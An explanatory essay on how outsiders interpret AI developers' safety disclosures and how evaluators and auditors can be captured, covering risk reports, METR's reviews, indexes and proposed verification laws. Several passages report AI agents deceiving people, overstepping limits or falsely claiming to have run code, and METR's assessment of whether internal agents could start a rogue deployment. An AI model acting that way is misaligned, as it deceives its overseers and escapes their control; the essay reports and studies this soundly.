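# Who should interpret technical disclosures from AI developers, and how intermediaries get captured

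## What AI developers disclose, and why someone has to interpret it

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish long technical documents about what those models can do and how dangerous they are. Officials, customers, investors and reporters make decisions that depend on these documents, but most of them cannot evaluate one without help. They rely on intermediaries, which are people or organizations that turn a company's disclosures into judgements others can use. Nonprofit testing groups, government institutes, commercial auditors and independent bloggers all do some of this work for AI. People disagree about which of them should do it and who should pay. Finance has had a similar argument for decades, because lenders and shareholders also depend on specialists to assess companies for them.

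### The documents

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report tests of the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Outsiders sometimes write part of it. The November 2026 card for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 contains a summary by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced models. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic then had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording (METR, 2026).

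A safety framework underlies the cards. In it, a developer sets out in advance which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

Risk reports are newer. In a risk report, a developer argues that the danger from its models is at a stated level, and the published version often has parts removed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was the company's first under the current version of its policy. Unlike a system card, it covers the company's safeguards as well as its models, includes models that Anthropic runs only internally, and gives an overall rating for each kind of catastrophe. The ratings were "very low" for automated research, "very low but not negligible" for sabotage by AI models and for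 known types of chemical and biological weapons, and "low", with substantial uncertainty, for novel weapons. Anthropic expects to publish such a report every three to six months.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is 186 pages long. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worked through it claim by claim and called it "a rough one to fully get through". He accepted many of the claims but found several hard to evaluate from outside, especially two about whether Anthropic's training methods could have produced a hidden and pervasive fault in a model's goals. The report includes a review of its argument by Claude, the company's own model. Mowshowitz noted that the trust that helps govern Anthropic had the power to request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

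### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and, with every new frontier model, a transparency report that summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and states how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They may cut trade secrets and security-sensitive material from the published documents, but must describe what kind of material they cut and why.

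New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely. It sets a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours, and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator.

In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act binds providers of general-purpose models, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter send their safety framework, along with a report on each of their most capable models, to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models. The public may get only a summary of these documents. The developers also commit, with some exceptions, to bring in independent outside evaluators.

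The fullest European documents therefore go to a regulator, while the Californian ones are public but less detailed. Neither state law requires a developer to hire an outside auditor, and none of these regimes makes an official responsible for explaining to buyers or voters what a particular model's report means. No single document covers everything, either. Anthropic wrote in February that its risk report might satisfy some legal requirements and that it would address the rest separately, so readers who want a full account have to combine several documents.

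### What the documents leave out

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. In the 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* covers the models o3 and o4-mini. The first 29 indicators concern training data, computing power, energy and related inputs. OpenAI scored on one of them, for naming its web crawler and explaining how site owners can block it. It did not disclose the size of its training data, the computing power used for the final training run, or anything about the pay of the people who labelled data.

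Some of the zeros were for vague disclosures rather than missing ones. OpenAI had written that its data pipeline "includes rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks", and the graders gave no credit because the sentence contains no substantive information about the processing. But developers guard information about data and computing power for commercial reasons, so this is a harsh sample, and it doesn't show how well OpenAI reported its safety tests.

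A paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, draws on 186 reports that developers released with their models, 248 evaluation sources from third parties, and interviews with developers. It found that developers' own reporting on bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour was sparse and often superficial, and that their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and uneven performance more broadly and rigorously.

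The matter can't be left entirely to outsiders, because only a developer can report with authority where its data came from, who did the content moderation, what the work cost and what infrastructure it used. According to the interviews, companies give such disclosures low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a rule. An intermediary can test a public model for bias without permission, but it can find out who labelled the training data only if the developer chooses, or is legally required, to disclose it.

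Readers can also miss what a developer does disclose unless someone picks out what matters. Most coverage of the August risk report led with Anthropic's decision to raise its rating for misalignment (the danger from models acting on aims their makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that the gravest disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. There, Anthropic reported that filters meant to stop a model from helping to build a biological weapon had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months.

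### Four jobs and six kinds of reader

"Interpreting" a disclosure can mean any of four jobs, and they call for different resources.

Checking a statement means finding out whether it is true, that is, whether the company ran the test it describes and got the score it reports. This takes access to records. Explaining means saying what a true statement implies, for instance whether a test was hard enough that a dangerous model would have stood out. This takes technical judgement and often some non-public information. Comparing two companies means putting them on one scale, which is difficult while each developer picks its own tests and sets its own thresholds. Recommending means telling a particular reader what to do, which depends on what that reader stands to lose as well as on the model.

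| Who needs the result | A decision they have to make | The job they lean on most |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Whether to open an inquiry into a developer's account of an incident | Checking |
| Corporate buyers | Which developer's model to let loose on company systems | Comparing |
| Investors | What to pay for a developer's shares, given the chance that a safety problem delays a release | Explaining |
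| Insurers | Whether to cover losses that a model causes, and at what premium | Comparing |
| Journalists | Which finding in a long report to lead with | Explaining |
| The public | Whether to back stricter rules on AI | Recommending |

A reader with some authority can be unable even to check what a company discloses. In August 2026 the US congressman Greg Casar led a demand for information about security incidents at Anthropic, and the company replied two weeks later. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office lists questions that Anthropic "failed to fully answer". One was which period, models and kinds of test were covered by the 141,006 runs the company had reviewed. Another was whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones. Readers can learn little from that count without knowing how thorough the search was.

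### A worked example: automated research at Anthropic

Both of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports have a section on automated research and development. These sections cover the risk that AI models could take over so much research, including research on AI itself, that progress outruns the institutions meant to keep it safe. METR reviewed both sections, with access to material that Anthropic did not publish.

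In February Anthropic rated the risk "very low". It argued that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It also argued that how well models did AI research would be an early sign of what they could do in other fields. Most of its automated tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

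METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the survey's answer options and framing. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. METR suggested adding an option for under 1%. It also thought the framing might push people towards low answers, because respondents read at the start that the survey was a main input to the decision on whether the model had reached Anthropic's next danger level.

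Anthropic's account also contained a plain inaccuracy. Five of the 16 participants had first given an answer other than the most sceptical one. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, and then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR learned from correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In fact, 15 people put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one did not say. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of those conversations. The error was small, but nobody could have caught it from the public text.

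METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate to show it. On that evidence alone, METR wrote, it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion. METR relied instead on its own testing and on the public's having used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. METR also objected that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. Progress could still speed up enormously if models did all the coding and ran all the experiments while people only set the direction.

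The terms of the review affect how much readers can rely on it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it, and it removed nothing from the review. METR said it wanted to limit such rights to redaction in future. On 27 April METR delivered two versions, one judging the report as it stood and one allowing for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR advised readers to prefer the first. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

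By August the argument had moved to how much AI was speeding up AI research. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July, the threshold is crossed when the company observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not doubled its speed, according to *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (Benzinga, 2026). SiliconANGLE reported that the company said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

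*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was closer to the threshold, with Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private numbers to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

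At double speed, a year's worth of progress at the old pace takes about 182 and a half days, and at 1.97 times the old pace it takes a little over 185. No one can measure AI progress finely enough to detect a three-day gap. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was true of the central estimate, but a reader would naturally have assumed that the company was some way below its own warning threshold. Anthropic did believe that its estimate was probably too high, and it had said publicly that its confidence was falling. Still, a regulator or an investor would have wanted to see the private report's sentence about plausibly exceeding two.

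METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again reached a mixed verdict. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared the same day, with a majority of its most informative evidence redacted. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, notes that in the same week Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read the published evidence as showing that the company had already met it.

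METR checked and explained a good deal across the two reviews, but it did not compare Anthropic with other developers. It addressed its recommendations to Anthropic, on how to run better surveys and track better indicators. An insurer who read both reviews would understand Anthropic's argument much better but would still not know whether a rival's models were safer. Timing also limits the reviews' usefulness. The August report described the company as of 15 July, and METR's review of it became public 113 days later.

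### What capture is

METR criticised a company that controlled its access and, in the spring, could have blocked publication. An intermediary in that position might become less willing to criticise through capture, which is a lasting shift in its judgements towards the interests of the company it judges or another sponsor, to its readers' detriment. Capture doesn't require anyone to lie or take a bribe, and the people involved may not notice it.

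Over time, honest error, incompetence and capture produce different patterns of mistakes. A careful evaluator still gets some verdicts wrong, but its mistakes fall on both sides, and it corrects them when someone points them out. An incompetent evaluator makes more mistakes because it lacks skill, time or data, but they favour no one in particular. A captured evaluator's mistakes tend to favour whoever has something it wants, and better training does not remove them. One lenient verdict is therefore weak evidence of any of the three. For example, METR dropped its complaint about the miscounted answer from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to fix the count, and it left the complaint in the original.

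Capture can be hard to distinguish from honest error when a developer chooses the evidence. An evaluator who sees only favourable material may be too lenient every time, even if its judgement is unbiased, because it does not know what is missing. It is captured if it does know but keeps quiet for fear of seeing even less next year.

The pressure can come from several sources. An intermediary that depends on fees from the company it judges may soften a verdict to keep the customer. One that hopes for future business from the company, such as a consulting contract, has a similar motive. A developer can also respond to an unwelcome report by withholding data or early models from its writer. Evaluators who want jobs at the developer have a reason not to make enemies there. A nonprofit may avoid conclusions that its donors would dislike, whether those donors favour the AI industry or want to restrain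 it. Official reliance, where a law or rule attaches a benefit to an intermediary's verdict, weakens the penalty for careless work because the verdict is worth having whatever its quality.

Financial markets have three professions that have lived with these pressures for a long time.

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The largest are Moody's, S&P and Fitch. The borrower usually pays for the grade, an arrangement called issuer-pays. Regulators have at times used the grades in rules about what banks and funds may hold.

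Sell-side analysts work at banks and brokers and publish forecasts and recommendations on companies' shares. The companies do not pay them for the research, but the analysts want time with the companies' managers, and their employers may want the companies' banking business.

Proxy advisers, mainly ISS and Glass Lewis, recommend how investors should vote at shareholder meetings. Investors pay for these recommendations, an arrangement called user-pays, so the advisers do not depend on the companies they judge for that income.

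## The case for independent nonprofits and open critics

Some AI safety researchers think the best interpreters of a developer's disclosures are technical experts who take no money from that developer and who publish their work so that others can check it. Their main complaint is that developers mostly assess themselves. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

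*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that developers ran 68% of them. There are few outside evaluators, the same ones appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate.

Some independent researchers negotiate access to things the public can't see. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for examining how models behave, tested OpenAI's o3 before its release in 2025 and published cases in which the model claimed to have run code it had not run.

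Other researchers work from what companies publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, draws on this material, as do campaigning nonprofits and commentators such as Zvi Mowshowitz. A company can't withhold evidence from these researchers without withholding it from everyone else, but they have to take much of what they read on trust.

### Cotra's argument for publishing the evidence

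By September 2026, several AI companies had reported incidents in which models acted against their developers' intentions, and people in the industry were discussing whether outside evaluators could verify promises to slow development. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, replied that this took things in the wrong order.

Cotra's argument starts from the lack of a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra calls companies' claims about risk "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove cleanly, and adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. In Anthropic's February report, METR could check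 the count of survey answers, but no record exists against which anyone could check the claim that a risk is "very low".

Cotra argues that if there is little to verify, outsiders should put their effort into producing evidence, by forming hypotheses about what could go wrong inside a developer and finding ways to test them, as scientists do. METR has proposed three subjects for such work: what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether training hides signs of something worse; whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without being caught; and how much automation is speeding up the company's research.

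The investigators would then publish as much of the underlying evidence as they could. Readers would still have to trust them not to lie, but could use the evidence to form their own view on hard scientific questions instead of relying on the investigators' judgement.

Cotra expects publication to help rival companies, outside scientists, and readers trying to judge the evaluators. To agree on safety standards, developers need to know each other's practices in enough detail to try them, and private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially difficult. Researchers at AI companies already read each other's system cards for this purpose, but the cards rarely give enough detail. Outside scientists currently know too little to take part in the argument over standards. Their incentives also differ from those of company employees, because a catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone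 while they gain much less from going faster. If evaluators have to set out their evidence and methods, companies will find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones.

The benefit to rivals is the hardest to secure, because the details a competitor would need to copy a safety practice are often the ones a company wants to keep from competitors. Readers also can't retrace an evaluator's reasoning when the evidence is withheld, as in METR's heavily redacted October assessment of Anthropic. Cotra concedes that full transparency isn't achievable. METR's report on its August investigation of an AI agent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and the code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader's interpretation of that report would be "about as good as mine".

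A certifier, by contrast, compares a company with an agreed standard and announces whether it passed, and the reader relies on the certifier's word. Cotra leaves room for certification later, but argues that nobody yet knows enough to write the standard and that the industry could learn enough through published evidence. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* similarly recommends that companies compile the evidence on current risks and discuss the biggest problems with their own practices, instead of publishing a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

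Readers have to do more work under this approach. An insurance underwriter can act on a pass or a fail but may not know what to do with forty pages of test results. Somebody has to analyse the evidence as well as produce it. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* suggests that the two tasks need such different skills that perhaps no organisation should do both. If so, evaluators with access would need open critics to explain their findings.

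### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, shows what gathering evidence with inside access involves. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.

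METR wrote a private report for each of four companies. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR combined those facts with public evidence and its own tests in a report on all four. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. The companies had no right to approve the text, an arrangement METR called a "meaningful improvement" on earlier ones.

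METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any human's knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. The evidence on means, or the agents' abilities, in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

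METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have kept it running if the company had made a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this limit to weaken within months. No company's own report could have supported a conclusion about all four companies, and critics who work from public documents could not have seen most of the evidence about internal use.

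METR examined companies rather than individual models at release, because developers use their best models internally first. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, made the same point in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026): "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

METR made concessions in exchange for this access, which it listed itself. Any company could leave the pilot without public notice at any point before it approved its disclosures, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that such exit clauses encourage developers to take part but also let them keep adverse findings from the public. METR also wrote that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected some of its decisions, and that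 it had tried not to invite comparisons between them, so a corporate buyer could not learn from the report which of the four was safest.

### Working from public documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, collects evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts use it to grade each company. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first of nine with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The overall grade is an average, so it can hide large differences between areas. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for "existential safety", which covers its preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

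The institute can give a company a failing grade because it needs nothing from the company. But it has little evidence when a company stays silent. It sent all nine companies a survey, and none of the three that failed returned it. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor safety practice, so an F may reflect either. It also says it has to assume that official reports are truthful.

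Some of the indicators are also closer to campaigning than to measurement. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. The institute publishes the evidence it gave to the expert graders but keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can check the facts but can't see where the graders disagreed.

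Commentators publish faster than reviewers like METR. The day after Anthropic released its August report, the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarized it for people who work in computer security. It highlighted the lapse in the biological-weapons filters and the higher misalignment rating. METR's review of a single section came out nearly twelve weeks later, though it drew on material that no blogger had.

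Commentators can also compare what a company does with what it promised. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but pointed out that the agreements fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Anyone who remembered the pledge could have made this comparison.

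Outsiders can find flaws in an argument without special access. The 2025 essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objected that developers reported strong test results, especially on biological and cyber threats, without explaining why those results indicated safety. A year later METR, which had seen the private material, made a similar objection to Anthropic's section on automated research. Outsiders have much more trouble detecting facts that a company leaves out. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, had doubted that risk reports would be worth much, but changed his mind when he saw how much alarming material Anthropic had volunteered in August. He added the condition "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which he had no way to check.

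### What the findings have changed

Publishing a finding is of limited use if nobody acts on it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, Harvard, November 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for public signs of such action. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might amount to a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 of those met the study's criteria for significant risk.

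For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 findings, or 86%. They found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

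A developer that fixed a problem quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, counts as not having responded. The 25 findings counted as getting a response are therefore better read as a minimum, and companies did not necessarily ignore the other 86%. The sample also mixes nonprofits with government institutes and universities, so it can't show whether nonprofits get better or worse results than the others. The count would also miss, for example, a corporate buyer who read a finding and chose a different model.

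Even with those allowances, the result casts some doubt on the idea that publicity disciplines developers. A company that has fixed a hazard has some reason to say so, although its lawyers may prefer not to confirm that the hazard existed. Casper and colleagues don't think publication is enough, and recommend formal mechanisms for access, response and follow-up, modelled on oversight of industries such as food, drugs and transport. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case in which Britain's AI Security Institute had been unable to verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and OpenAI had no obligation to listen to its evaluators anyway.

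### Weak points the evaluators admit

In *The situation we are in*, METR calls itself and similar evaluators "woefully under-resourced compared to the scale and pace of AI development". They struggle to build tests quickly enough, to read and answer all the developers' safety claims, and to carry out the assessments that companies and governments request. Some tests are also expensive. One tester told Axios that measuring whether a model can exploit serious unpublished software flaws would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

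Projects that depend on one person can stop. Zach Stein-Perlman ran two websites that tracked what AI companies did and claimed about safety. When the Future of Life Institute compiled its July 2026 index, neither site had been updated since September 2025. The institute still used one for its list of companies' safety research and had to add the later papers itself.

Funding is also uncertain. METR credits donors with making its recent hiring possible, but no donor has to give again next year. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funds much of the outside testing that appears in system cards, so if one withdrew, it could hurt several evaluators at once. Curi (2026) also notes, in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded AI safety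 work.

Researchers who probe models without an invitation run legal risks. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research* describes a March 2024 letter in which more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour for outside evaluation of AI. The signatories noted that people who look for flaws in ordinary software already had such protections. At the workshop later that year, the researcher Deb Raji listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers AI auditors face.

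Intermediaries who wait for a developer's invitation depend on its goodwill and on its confidence that they can keep information secret. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier that year. The key was only for public models, but a developer deciding whether to share an unreleased model would want to know about the theft.

Voluntary access also leaves large gaps in coverage. METR lists 15 evaluation reports on particular models since March 2023. It produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen), which METR tested without the companies' involvement. Google and Meta joined the Frontier Risk Report, but METR lists no evaluation of an individual model from either company or from xAI.

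## The case for licensed private verifiers that developers pay

METR can examine only the companies that give it access. Some legal scholars, policy researchers and members of Congress would use legislation to address this. Under their proposal, the government sets a level of safety and licenses several private organisations to judge whether developers have reached it. Each developer chooses one of these independent verification organisations (IVOs, or verifiers) and pays for its work. The government can withdraw the licence of a verifier that does the job badly.

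### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, described the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Governments would require companies to buy regulation from licensed private regulators. The government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the private regulators would compete to find the best ways of meeting it. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary version. Developers that opt in and earn a certificate would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

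Fathom, an organisation that promotes the verifier model, proposes a similar scheme for the states in *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*. A state would set goals after consulting the public, and licensed verifiers would write the technical criteria for meeting them. Companies that volunteer and pass would earn a seal of approval, which a state could combine with some protection from lawsuits. Companies would lose the seal if they let their standards slip, and verifiers would lose their licences if they were no longer independent of the industry.

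Supporters argue that legislators don't know enough to write technical rules for AI, and that their rules would soon be out of date. A licensed verifier can hire specialists and change its tests without waiting for a new statute. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Fathom also expects companies to compete on safety once buyers can see who has passed. That competition depends on buyers knowing which verifiers are strict, because a company that only wants to pass will look for the easiest one.

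Another advantage is funding. METR and similar groups rely heavily on donors, and a government institute needs its budget renewed every year. If developers have to buy verification, verifiers' income grows with the industry they check.

### The version modelled on professional audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits that borrow from the way accountants check company finances. Private auditors, some of them nonprofits, would examine confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. Brundage and colleagues disagree with Cotra about how much publishing evidence can achieve, arguing that companies have good reason to keep many safety details confidential and that the details need expert interpretation anyway. The paper's many contributors include Ball and people from METR, Apollo Research and Fathom, though a contributor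 need not endorse every claim in it.

The auditors would check a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would need access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. A company could protect its most sensitive material by showing it to only a few auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

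Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for advanced AI in general. At level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more non-public information and depend less on what the company tells them. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, so even a good audit leaves some risk that the company misled the auditor.

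An audit can also go out of date within days because developers keep changing their models. The paper proposes that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change.

To keep auditors independent, the paper recommends that they disclose their financial relationships and that people moving between auditors and developers wait out a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent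 on the companies they audit, so it supports private auditing without endorsing payment by developers.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would make verification mandatory for the largest developers. It provides for two separate private reviews.

| | Compliance audit | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
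| Question | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's practices good enough? |
| Reviewer | A competent third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | A verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Rule on payment | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | None in the bill |

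The bill requires a developer to "retain" a licensed verifier, which suggests that the developer chooses and pays the verifier. But the bill's ban on payment that depends on the result applies only to the compliance audit. For verifiers, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding. Those rules could extend the ban to verifiers, though the bill doesn't require this.

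The government sets one outcome, which the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer achieves it if its precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Applicants for a licence submit a plan describing their tests and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every part of it adequate. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for allowing this flexibility instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

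Approving verifiers' methods in advance could correct a weakness in today's commercial testing. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence says that "a hundred percent of the time, I am co-working to help define good" with the client. This is useful when a company wants a test designed around its own product, but in a safety review it would let the company help set the standard it is judged by. A verifier that had already committed to a method would have less room to negotiate.

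Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers get access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and their work covers models that a company uses only internally. A verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't keep an unfavorable report from the regulator. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, and may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material from that copy if it explains the cuts. Officials who think a developer has cut too much can ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions. Readers of METR's heavily redacted October assessment of Anthropic had no such official to ask for a review.

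The bill also sets a deadline meant to limit the kind of delay that made METR's reviews of Anthropic less useful. If a verifier decides that new information has invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it has seven days to report this.

After an ordinary report, the developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether the response is adequate. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to respond, but none for declining to make the recommended changes. The Under Secretary's rules could still make some corrections compulsory. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model. Most of the public evaluations studied by Casper and colleagues seem to have lacked procedures like these for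 turning findings into action.

The bill entered the House on 23 July and went to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). A cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That month OpenAI endorsed parts of it, the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026). Nat Purser, who directs US policy at AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far but wanted further changes (statement carried by Capitol Releases).

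### What a pass is worth

The FRONTIER Act gives a developer no legal protection for a favourable report, though other versions of the scheme do. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that failed, would have let the state's attorney general approve private certifiers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers could have used it as a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. Connecticut's version is a pilot for up to five verifiers, and Virginia has opted for a study.

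A liability shield gives developers a reason to volunteer for certification, but it's also a clear case of official reliance, and it gives them good reason to pick the certifier most likely to approve their model. People the model later injures bear the loss if the certificate is wrong, yet they have no say in who issues it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would gain less from a lenient report, but it would still benefit, because a good report reassures customers and shareholders and a bad one could lead to new restrictions. The law would also guarantee demand for verifiers' services, regardless of how useful their reports were.

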